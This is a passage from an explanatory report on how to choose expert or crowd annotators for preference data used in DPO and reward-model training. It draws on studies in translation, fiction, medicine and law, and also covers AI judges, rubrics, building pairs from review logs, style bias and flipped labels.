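Translation is a good test of the value of expertise because a translator's skills are easy to define and evaluators can check an answer against the source text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier experiment covering 11 languages. Crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and made very few corrections when editing them.

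In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran a more detailed comparison at Google. They had crowd workers and professional translators rate ten German translations of the same English news texts, three by people and seven by machines, sentence by sentence from 0 to 6. The professionals' average ratings ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, with the three human translations on top, while the crowd's ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31. The crowd also rated two of the human translations highest, but ranked the third, a deliberately free paraphrase, below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favor literal translations, which are easier to rate. For Chinese into English, the professionals again ranked the human translations highest, while the crowd ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh.

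Freitag and colleagues also asked other professionals to mark errors, and weighted each error by its severity. The resulting ranking mostly agreed with the professionals' simple scores. For Chinese-to-English translation, it correlated negatively with the official ranking from a 2020 translation competition, which used crowd ratings. This disagreement may exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the competition's raters compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original. The ratings from 0 to 6 are a fairer comparison, although each sentence had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd.

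Although the translation systems in this study are long out of date, its reasoning should also apply to chatbots. Freitag and colleagues write that inexperienced raters can give a useful signal while translations are poor, but that noise or bias may obscure this signal as quality rises. Expertise might therefore matter more as models improve.

Literary writing is different because readers who disagree about which passage is better have no source text to check. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and three AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

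When the models worked from a prompt alone, MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers preferred the AI's. The trained readers picked the AI passage for quality in about 27% of comparisons (an odds ratio of 0.13), and the general readers picked it in about 57% (1.82). The trained readers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for the general readers.

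The general readers may have had varied tastes rather than poor judgment, which is how Chakrabarty and colleagues explain their low agreement. The MFA-trained readers, however, were responding to real differences between the passages. The more confidently a detection program flagged a passage as machine-written, the less they liked it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not rate such passages lower. The trained readers may also have favored their own profession's style, since the writers of the human passages served as judges, though never of their own work.

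Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and both groups preferred the AI passages, the MFA readers in 58% of comparisons for quality and the general readers in 70%. The gap between the two groups therefore depended on the text as well as on the readers, and it was widest when the AI passages had a flaw that only one group minded. A publisher of literary fiction would have good reason to train on the MFA readers' choices, but the maker of an app for light reading might do better with the general readers' choices.

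### Clinicians and patients

In medicine, the same answer can raise both kinds of question. Whether a dose is correct doesn't depend on the patient's opinion, but only the patient knows whether the explanation made sense to them.

Expert and crowd judgments can agree closely. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, put 80 questions from German patient organizations to three chatbots and Google Search, then had patients and rheumatologists rank the answers. Patients ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first for 59% of the questions and rheumatologists for 63%, and both groups usually ranked Google last. But the rheumatologists judged the answers from all four systems largely correct, so there were few errors for them to catch. The study was also small, with five patients per disease and five physicians, and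 individual raters within each group barely agreed with one another, so the shared preference for Gemini appeared only in the averages.

Empathy is another point of agreement. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review and meta-analysis, found that patients, clinicians and third parties all tend to rate AI answers as equal to or better than physicians' answers for expressed empathy. Kumar and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since lay raters and experts can prefer the same response while disagreeing about how empathic it is.

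Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, found that laypeople were most satisfied with AI answers to questions about the heart, while clinicians gave their highest ratings for information and empathy to answers about endocrinology (hormonal disorders). This is weak evidence that the two groups disagree, because there were only 30 lay participants, none of them had sent the original messages, and they rated their satisfaction while the clinicians rated quality.

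*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared how a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged answers to questions about medicines. All three preferred the physician's answer to the chatbot's at least 97% of the time. They disagreed much more about mistakes. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.94 for preferences and 0.49 for errors. Because a DPO pair records only which answer won, expertise can change the labels only when the better answer isn't obvious. Here the expert noticed more errors than the beginner, but a dataset built from either one's comparisons would have been almost the same.

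Experts also have systematic tendencies of their own. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. The most preferred model received a failing score for harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 5% for the third most preferred model.

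The models had not all answered the same questions, so those two percentages are only loosely comparable. Completeness in medicine is also a matter of safety as well as style, because leaving out a warning can hurt someone. The study had no lay group, so it can't show whether patients would have judged the answers less well than clinicians did. But it does show that presentation can influence clinicians' preferences. A clinician who notices a problem in an answer may still choose it because the rest reads well.

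### How often a different pool changes the label

The fields described so far were chosen because expertise in them is easy to recognize. General preference datasets mix every kind of prompt, and few record who gave each label. MultiPref, released in 2024, records this for 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts labeled each comparison.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured what changes when experts replace the crowd. The two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so the "expert label" for half the data depends on a rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the share of opposite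 winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie-breaking rule.

The six models ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Jha argues that this was partly luck. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items, the ranking changed in 28% of the samples. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the probability that at least one changes place is 86%, and with twenty it is 99.97%. These figures assume that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which Jha could check with only six models.

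Crowd labels can rank models in the same order as expert labels and still be worse for training. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions about medicines. On 100 of them, one model is confident and wrong while the other is hesitant and right, and each model is the confident one 50 times. Pharmacists always choose the right answer, and crowd workers choose the confident one. Each model wins 50 of these 100 comparisons under either set of labels, so the disagreement doesn't change the win rates or the ranking. But DPO on the crowd's labels trains a model toward the confident mistake in all 100 comparisons, because it learns from what the preferred answers have in common, regardless of which model wrote them.

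If the reversed labels followed no pattern, they would mostly weaken the training signal rather than bias it. Jha did not look for such a pattern or train any models. The paper presents the effect on training as a conjecture, which is reasonable but untested.

Jha's findings also call for caution because they come from a single independent researcher and rest mostly on one dataset. Jha found similar figures in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, with different labels on 30.5% of 246 items and opposite winners on 8.5%. But that comparison was between the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, so it doesn't directly show how experts differ from crowd workers. The gap between MultiPref's experts and its crowd may also be much smaller than the gap between pharmacists and the general public. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), all 189 annotators came from Prolific, and their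 education determined who counted as an expert.

It is also unclear how much of the 9.2% reflects a difference between the groups. Suppose that on every item, 66% of people in each group would choose one answer, 17% the other and 17% a tie. Two people would then disagree 51% of the time, about as often as MultiPref's experts do. Even though the groups are identical, a unanimous pair from one would give a different label from a unanimous pair from the other on 21% of items, and name the opposite winner on 10%. Real items vary in difficulty, which should lower those figures, so some of the gap that Jha measured is probably real. But MultiPref has only two people from each group on an item, and measuring how often one unanimous pair of experts contradicts another would take at least four experts per item.

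### AI judges side with the crowd

Experts are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to judge answers instead. Jha tested three such judges on 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The last column of the table gives the share of verdicts that flipped when the order changed. The other columns cover only the comparisons in which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

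| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Lean toward crowd | Flips with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

All three judges sided more with the crowd. The lean is modest, and it shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points in Jha's planned main analysis, which keeps the inconsistent verdicts. In that analysis, two of the three results are compatible with no lean. Other choices mattered more than the pool. For example, one judge agreed with itself on only 47.2% of items when Jha changed its answer format.

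An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger gap in specialist fields. For each of two fields, dietetics and clinical psychology, ten experts and ten lay users compared answers to 25 prompts. GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with the lay users 80% of the time, with the dietitians 64% and with the psychologists 60%. The experts agreed among themselves 73% of the time, so their own disagreements explain only part of the difference. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points and lowered its agreement with lay users by the same amount.

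The written explanations help show where GPT-4, the judge, disagreed with the experts. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The experts often wanted short answers that a client could absorb, and one psychologist praised an answer for not overwhelming a reader who might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 did not flag, such as a suggestion of a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms.

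Szymanski and colleagues suggest that AI judges resemble lay users because developers trained them largely on lay users' preferences. Jha raises the same possibility, but neither study tests it. Whatever the cause, an AI judge looks like a poor replacement for an expert in these fields. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models could tell complete from incomplete answers to patients' medical questions, using clinicians' annotations as the standard. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the cases they were looking for, clinicians would still have to read over 90% of the answers.

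### Whose judgment should count

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that which group to follow when experts and crowds disagree depends on what the annotators are there to do, and distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, annotators apply the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer has time for. In *evidence*, they tell the developer something it doesn't know about the facts or about what a community thinks. In *authority*, they have standing to decide how the model should behave because they represent the people it affects.

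The roles call for different responses when the developer disagrees with a label. If the annotators are extending the developer's judgment, it can overrule them. If they are providing evidence, it has to consider that they may be right. If they have authority, it should accept their decision even when it thinks they are wrong. Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension, since its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's early work is closer to treating labels as evidence, because its researchers mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

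| Question for the annotator | Role | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject |
| Is it offensive to repeat swear words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | People who share or can reproduce the developer's preferences |
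| Should the model say who won a disputed election? | Authority | A random, representative sample of the public |

Hiring experts is justified when their feedback serves as evidence about facts. A pharmacist's training is a good reason to believe her about bleeding risk, but it gives her no special right to decide how friendly a chatbot should be. When feedback serves as authority, choosing only pharmacists would defeat the purpose because they wouldn't represent the public. Feedback that serves as extension can also call for experts in one situation that Coyne describes. If the developer simply wants the model to be medically correct, someone who knows medicine can best carry out that wish.

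The role also determines what disagreement means. Low agreement about a dose suggests that somebody is wrong or that the question leaves out something important, while low agreement about what is offensive may accurately reflect a divided public. Coyne therefore advises against using kappa as a quality check for judgments of offensiveness. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this view to experts on subjective tasks, and treats their disagreements as something to study rather than as noise. A kappa of 0.08 among general readers of fiction would worry a developer looking for one correct answer, but not one who wants to know what readers enjoy.

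The case for lay judgment is strongest on questions the user is best placed to answer. A patient can tell whether an explanation was clear, whether its tone was patronizing, and whether it addressed their worry. For six of their empathy measures, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people seeking support, which they could compare with the crowd's and the experts' ratings. The crowd agreed with the support-seekers more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. If the aim is for people to feel understood, the experts' stricter standard may be the wrong one to train on. Kumar and colleagues warn that some of this agreement may arise because support-seekers and crowd workers both inflate their ratings out of politeness.

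Coyne would leave tone largely to developers because the product is theirs, while accepting that annotators may know more about what customers like. For a medical chatbot, this seems to defer too much to the developer, since patients can best judge whether they understand an answer. In Coyne's terms, though, patients would be providing evidence about their own needs rather than exercising authority. Authority in the strict sense requires a representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow, and the usual crowd of contractors meets neither condition.

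Lay judges need to be matched to the task as much as experts do. They should resemble the intended users in age, language, illness or whatever else affects how people read the answer. A healthy 25-year-old on Prolific may be no better than a pharmacist at guessing what an 80-year-old on warfarin will find clear.

Many prompts call for both groups. Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and choosing annotators separately for each, so that pharmacists would say whether the advice about ibuprofen is safe and patients would say whether they could follow it. When it isn't obvious that experts are necessary, a developer can run a trial on a few hundred prompts, in which two separate groups of experts and one group of crowd workers label the same pairs and give a short reason for each choice. If the experts disagree with the crowd no more often than with each other, the task probably doesn't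 need experts. If they disagree with the crowd more often and the reasons mention wrong doses or missing warnings, the experts are worth paying for. If the reasons are mostly about tone, the developer should ask the people who will use the model.

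## What to ask experts for, and how to build the pairs

If a trial shows that pharmacists judge answers about medicines differently from crowd workers, and for good reasons, the developer still has to decide what to ask the pharmacists to do. They can write answers, compare them, correct them or write rules for scoring them. Comparisons directly provide the preference pairs that DPO trains on, but a developer can also build pairs from the other three.

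### Four ways to spend an expert's hour

| Task | What it yields | Main cost | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an answer | A demonstration for SFT | The most time per answer | The model rarely gets the answer right |
| Compare two answers | A preference pair | Little time per pair, but many pairs | The model produces both good and bad answers |
| Correct an answer | A demonstration and a closely matched pair | Grows with the number of mistakes | The answer is nearly right |
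| Write scoring rules | A score for any number of new answers | Heavy work at the start, plus an automatic judge | Experts can define a good answer in advance |

An expert comparing answers can only pick the better of the ones she is shown. If a model gets a dose wrong in every attempt, ranking those attempts gives no information about the right dose, so a pharmacist should write the answer herself. Once the model gets the dose right some of the time, she can compare its answers instead, and she can judge many more than she could write. Correcting an answer suits cases where only a sentence or two is wrong.

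The best evidence on how much expert time comparisons take comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys evaluate AI-written work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 had written three versions for each task, using prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. Attorneys from the same pool compared versions in pairs and scored them against checklists that other legal experts had written. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, versus 0.15 for the checklists (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The comparisons also took less than half the time.

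Single comparisons were much less reliable than that correlation suggests. They matched the intended order about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the checklist scores, so a developer needs several judgments per pair or many pairs. The test may also have disadvantaged the checklists, which score particular legal content, because the prompts may have changed qualities that the checklists don't cover. The researchers compared ways of evaluating answers and did not train a model on either kind of feedback.

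Their explanation is still plausible. A lawyer may recognize a persuasive brief at once but be unable to list in advance everything that makes it persuasive. Checklists are also prone to halo effects, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every item.

### How far scoring rules have replaced comparisons

A rubric is a list of scoring criteria, each with a weight. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A judge model takes the prompt, the answer and one criterion as input, and outputs whether the answer meets that criterion. A program adds up the weights of the criteria met, and the total is the reward for reinforcement learning.

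Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks about drinking grapefruit juice. The juice can raise the drug's level in the blood and lead to muscle damage. A pharmacist might give 5 points for advising against the juice, 3 for explaining the risk to muscles and 2 for telling the patient to report muscle pain. If one answer scores 8 and another 2, the developer knows which criteria each met, while a comparison would have recorded only that the first answer was preferred. The developer can also use the two answers as a DPO pair, with the 8-point answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

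Rubrics first became prominent in evaluation. Physicians wrote the material for HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a healthcare benchmark that grades answers against rubrics. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites HealthBench and two 2026 surveys of rubrics. Developers have also used rubrics as training rewards, and *RUBAS* (2026) lists examples in medical and scientific reasoning, instruction following and long multi-turn tasks.

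Once experts have written a rubric, a judge model can apply it cheaply. In a small demonstration, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about four fifths of a set of 402 prompts, which had an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. The judge model cost about $12 for the whole run. On the 81 prompts held back for validation, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The average training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then fell.

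Rubrics can compete with very large collections of preference pairs. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that a rubric-based judge averaged 84.9 across reward-model benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. The two systems used different underlying models, and neither was compared with expert labels. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which rubric training beat preference-trained reward models at instruction following. In medicine and science, however, the work they cite shows an advantage only over judges that gave each answer a single overall score, which is a weaker baseline than expert comparisons.

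Many rubric systems also still use pairwise labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the verdict matches a recorded preference. Without such training, machine-written rubrics can do harm. In *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. It is still unclear whether machine-written rubrics can match those of experts in fields such as law, where even the reference answers are disputed.

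Rubrics have become a second main source of training signal for tasks that have no automatic test, but they have not made comparisons obsolete. Rubrics are the better choice when experts can agree on what an answer must contain and the developer is willing to run reinforcement learning. Comparisons are better when experts recognize quality more easily than they can define it, or when the developer wants the simplicity of DPO.

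### Choosing prompts and generating answers

A developer who chooses comparisons needs to start with prompts that resemble what users will ask. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took prompts that people had typed into chatbots from two public collections. They sampled the general and science prompts across topics and levels of complexity. Annotators skipped prompts that contained personal data, needed recent news or called for more than 2,000 words. They also skipped every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would have skipped the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. A developer building a medical model can copy the procedure but will find little relevant training data in the dataset.

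Pairs that any reader could label waste an expert's time. In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used clinicians only where language models disagreed. They built a simulated psychiatric hospital in which chatbots interview virtual patients, make diagnoses and plan treatment. They trained five small models to grade this work, each scoring one quality, such as empathy or diagnostic rigor, from 1 to 5. To get training material, they ran each of 20 chatbots through 200 cases three times, which gave 12,000 consultations.

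Five large language models each wrote a graded evaluation of every piece of work. If enough of them gave the same grade, their evaluations became examples for supervised fine-tuning (45,236 in total). If not, the researchers classed the case as low-confidence, and a clinician picked the evaluation whose grade and reasoning fit best. The researchers marked every evaluation with that grade as chosen and the rest as rejected, which produced 3,823 preference pairs.

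This rule produces several pairs from each decision. If two evaluations gave a 4, three gave lower grades, and the clinician picked one of the 4s, that choice yields six pairs. But in three of them, the chosen response is the evaluation the clinician passed over, perhaps because its reasoning was poor. A model can learn the grade reliably from those three pairs, but the reasoning less reliably.

On new cases, the model graders matched the experts' grade exactly 64% of the time after SFT and 79% after DPO. The clinicians' choices were used only at the DPO stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new method from that of the new data. The test also included only work on which three experts had agreed unanimously, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Because the models grade consultations rather than conduct them, the result is evidence about building an expert-like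 judge and only indirectly about building a better chatbot.

Disagreement among outside models also differs from uncertainty in the model a developer wants to improve. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, looked for weak spots in their own reward model by testing it on pairs that people had already labeled. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs from an unchecked pool for each pair it got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. Language models then labeled the new pairs, but a developer could send them to experts instead.

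Both approaches can miss mistakes that models make with confidence. If all five judges prefer the cheerful reply about ibuprofen, no pharmacist sees it. A developer should therefore also send experts some randomly chosen prompts to learn how often the confident cases are wrong, and so whether the selection rule is safe.

For DPO, both answers should normally come from the model in training, which can write two or more replies to the same prompt. The experts then compare mistakes that model actually makes, in its own wording. Wang and colleagues instead used 17 models and paired answers from different ones. That variety suits a reward model, which may have to score answers from many sources, but in DPO on one model, much of the experts' effort would go into other models' errors.

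### Collecting the judgments

HelpSteer3-Preference is a useful example of the remaining steps because Wang and colleagues published their full instructions. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. The data company Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, science and code prompts, and the translation company Translated supplied them for the multilingual prompts. Science annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators needed fluency in the language. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair.

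Annotators shouldn't know who or what wrote an answer, since a famous model's name could sway them. The answers should appear in random order, so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't favor one model. A developer can check for this habit by averaging the ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings ran from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the average was -0.003.

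The annotators could rate either response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or say that neither was valid. The instructions reserved "much better" for large differences, such as a fully correct answer against one with a major mistake, and "slightly better" for small differences or matters of taste. Standard DPO ignores these grades, but recording them lets a developer leave out the slight preferences or give them less weight.

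Annotators could not mark a tie, and the instructions told those who saw no difference to slightly prefer the shorter response. If three people find two answers equally good and all follow this rule, the pair enters the training data with a unanimous preference based only on length. It is safer to offer a tie option and leave tied pairs out of DPO.

The option "Neither response is valid" matters more in medicine than in most fields, because both answers may be dangerous. Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any annotator chose this option. The prompts from such pairs are also good ones for a medical developer to give a pharmacist, who can write a new answer or correct an existing one.

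Each annotator also gave a reason of 10 to 50 words. DPO can't use the reasons, but they help a developer check what the experts were judging. Words related to correctness appeared in 62% of the reasons from the science pool and 49% of those from the general pool. If most of a pharmacist's reasons concern tone, the developer is paying for the wrong expertise or asking the wrong question. Developers can also draw on the reasons later for rubric criteria.

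Projects differ in what outside help they allow annotators. Wang and colleagues allowed web searches but banned AI tools. Liu and colleagues allowed both, as long as a person made the final decision. They measured the effect on a reward model that initially scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed raised it by 1.1, and adding the full protocol with search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2.

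The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment began, so the first gain could be noise, but the last gain is too large to be noise. The researchers don't describe their annotators as domain experts, and experts may need less help. But a pharmacist who can look up a drug interaction should label more accurately than one working from memory. It is less clear that experts should use AI assistants, because an annotator in a hurry may simply adopt the assistant's choice, and the developer would then pay expert rates for a label the AI chose.

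### What the agreement and accuracy figures mean

After collecting the ratings, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings for each pair that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. The finished dataset has 40,476 pairs. Its weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.89.

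That figure covers only the ratings that were kept. If five annotators give -3, -2, 2, 2 and 2, the procedure keeps the three 2s and records perfect agreement that the second response is better, although two of the five preferred the first.

Filtering by spread can produce a high kappa even from random ratings. If three annotators each picked one of the six grades at random, 60 of the 216 equally likely combinations would have a spread of no more than 2. Within those 60, the weighted kappa is 0.83. Keeping the closest three ratings out of five would push it higher. The real annotators surely did much better than chance, and Wang and colleagues list filtering among the reasons for the high kappa, along with careful recruitment and quality control. But we can't tell from a kappa of 0.89 how much of the agreement came from the annotators. Kappa before filtering, or the share of pairs that the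 filter removed, would be more informative.

Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each part of the dataset. They tested the models on RM-Bench, where many wrong answers differ from a correct one only by a small planted error, and on JudgeBench, which contains correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
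| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science (STEM) | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The science pairs did about as well as the general pairs with roughly a quarter of the data. The two sets had different prompts as well as different annotators, so the annotators' degrees may not explain the result. Science questions more often have a right answer, and both benchmarks test whether a model recognizes right answers, so science pairs might have been more useful whoever labeled them. The scores also differ by only about one point, and in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. The researchers chose the learning rate and stopping point separately for each set, which could easily shift a score by that much.

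The other two rows make the simple reading even less likely. The multilingual pool had the best score on RM-Bench, and its members needed only to be fluent in a language. The reward model trained on the software engineers' labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, below the 59.5% of the model trained on general pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the engineers' model scored lower because they had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark measures only correctness. If they are right, the instructions affected the labels at least as much as the qualifications did.

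Sending a few hundred of the science pairs to the general pool, under the same instructions, would give a cleaner comparison.

### Turning one log into several pairs

Many companies already have records of experts at work, such as pharmacists reviewing a chatbot's drafts before patients see them. These logs can be a cheap source of pairs if the developer records what each expert decided.

In the earlier simvastatin example, suppose the chatbot writes two drafts. Draft A says that a daily glass of grapefruit juice is fine. Draft B advises against it and explains the risk to muscles, but tells the patient to take the tablet in the morning, when the usual advice is the evening. The pharmacist rejects A, accepts B and changes "morning" to "evening", producing draft C. We can build three preference pairs from the log: B over A, C over B, and C over A.

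| Chosen | Rejected | Basis | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | The pharmacist accepted one draft and rejected the other | Warn against the juice, along with any other difference between the drafts |
| C | B | The pharmacist's edit | Write "evening" instead of "morning" |
| C | A | Inferred from the other two decisions | Mostly the same as B over A |

The pair that ranks B over A is close to an ordinary expert comparison. The pharmacist's standards may have shifted if she saw the drafts at different times, but not by enough to reverse a judgment about safety.

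The pair C over B isolates one fact, because the two texts are identical up to "morning". Such similarity can also cause likelihood displacement, so the developer should watch whether C itself becomes less likely. The pharmacist's edit fixed an error here, but if she had only replaced "tablet" with "pill", the pair would train the model on her taste in words. Asking reviewers to tag each edit as factual, safety-related or stylistic takes seconds and lets the developer drop the edits that don't matter.

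The pharmacist never compared C with A. A developer can safely conclude that she would prefer C, but the pair C over A adds almost nothing to the pair B over A. It also counts her rejection of A a second time, much like the overlapping pairs that made Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfit. If the developer keeps all three pairs, they should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test could include a pair nearly identical to one the model has trained on.

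C can also serve as a demonstration for SFT. A can't be used in DPO on its own, because DPO needs a better answer to the same prompt to pair with the rejected draft. The developer also shouldn't pair C with a weaker model's answer, because the pharmacist never saw that answer.

### When pairs teach style

Pairing an expert's text with a model's answer is a common shortcut in medicine because expert comparisons are expensive. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tested this shortcut on a model that answers questions about medical images. The reference answers in their data were short and structured, while the model's answers were longer and more explanatory. When they used the references as chosen responses and the model's answers as rejected ones, DPO taught the model to copy the length of the references. The model got better at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, but its medical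 accuracy did not improve correspondingly.

They then compared three ways of building the pairs, with the same training loss, on two sets of questions called SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

| How the pairs were built | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer over the model's own answer | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both answers in the style of the references | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both answers in the model's own style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

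Matching the style of the two answers in each pair helped on both SLAKE and VQA-RAD, but which style worked better depended on the questions. The model's own style worked better on SLAKE because of the open-ended questions, whose answers are long enough that the model can learn to prefer a style rather than a correct answer. On those questions, pairs with mismatched styles barely changed accuracy (47.5% before training, 47.8% after), while pairs in the model's style raised it to 55.4%. The reference style worked better on VQA-RAD, where answers are short.

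For the pairs in the model's own style, the researchers edited only the medical content of its answers. They paired each wrong answer with a corrected version and each right answer with a version containing a plausible error, then marked the correct version as preferred. The language model GPT-4o-mini helped make these edits and also graded the results, so no expert preferences were involved. The experiment is still a fair test of the pair format, and pharmacists can likewise change only the medical content when they correct drafts.

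Hiring people to compare two machine-written answers does not by itself keep length from influencing the labels. Wang and colleagues' reward model trained on all the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference preferred a concise correct answer to a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on the multilingual part, whose annotators had compared answers from the same set of models, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

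A developer can check for this problem before training by measuring how often the longer answer wins, and how well length and formatting alone predict the chosen response. If they predict it almost perfectly, the model can learn to favor those features instead of learning medicine. Dropping some of the lopsided pairs helps, as does adding pairs in which the better answer is longer. When a pharmacist has to write an entire answer from scratch, the developer can use it for SFT, have the retrained model write two answers to each of several similar questions, and ask her to compare them.

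## Handling disagreement and mistakes among annotators

Even good experts sometimes mark the wrong answer. A tired pharmacist might misread a dose or click the wrong button, so the training data records the worse answer as the preferred one. Isolated mistakes like these do limited harm, much less than mistakes that most annotators share. Some disagreements don't involve a mistake.

### What flipped labels do to the margin

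Suppose 90% of pharmacists would choose the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen over the cheerful reply. Write $p$ for that share and $\varepsilon$ for the share of labels that random slips reverse. The share of recorded labels that favor the warning is then

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and a quarter of the labels flip, $q$ is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the implied gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. The best margin for DPO is this gap divided by beta, so with beta at 0.1, it falls from 22.0 to 8.5.

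The warning still has majority support in the recorded labels, because random flips pull its share towards 50% but can't push it past 50% unless more than half the labels flip. The flips can still change the model's reply, though. In the earlier example, 70% support for the warning was enough to overcome the reference model's lean towards the cheerful reply, but 60% was not. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels reduces 70% support to 60%, so the model favours the cheerful reply.

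These targets describe what a model should learn from many similar pairs. A single pair with one label doesn't limit the model to these targets, and with enough training the model can memorize a flipped label as easily as a correct one.

Flipped labels also make each pair less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) showed that when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, a corrected version of DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same guaranteed quality. This means 1.6 times as many with 10% of labels flipped, 4 times with 25% and 25 times with 40%. The proof uses a much simpler model than a real chatbot, so these figures are only a rule of thumb.

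### When several crowd labels can replace an expert

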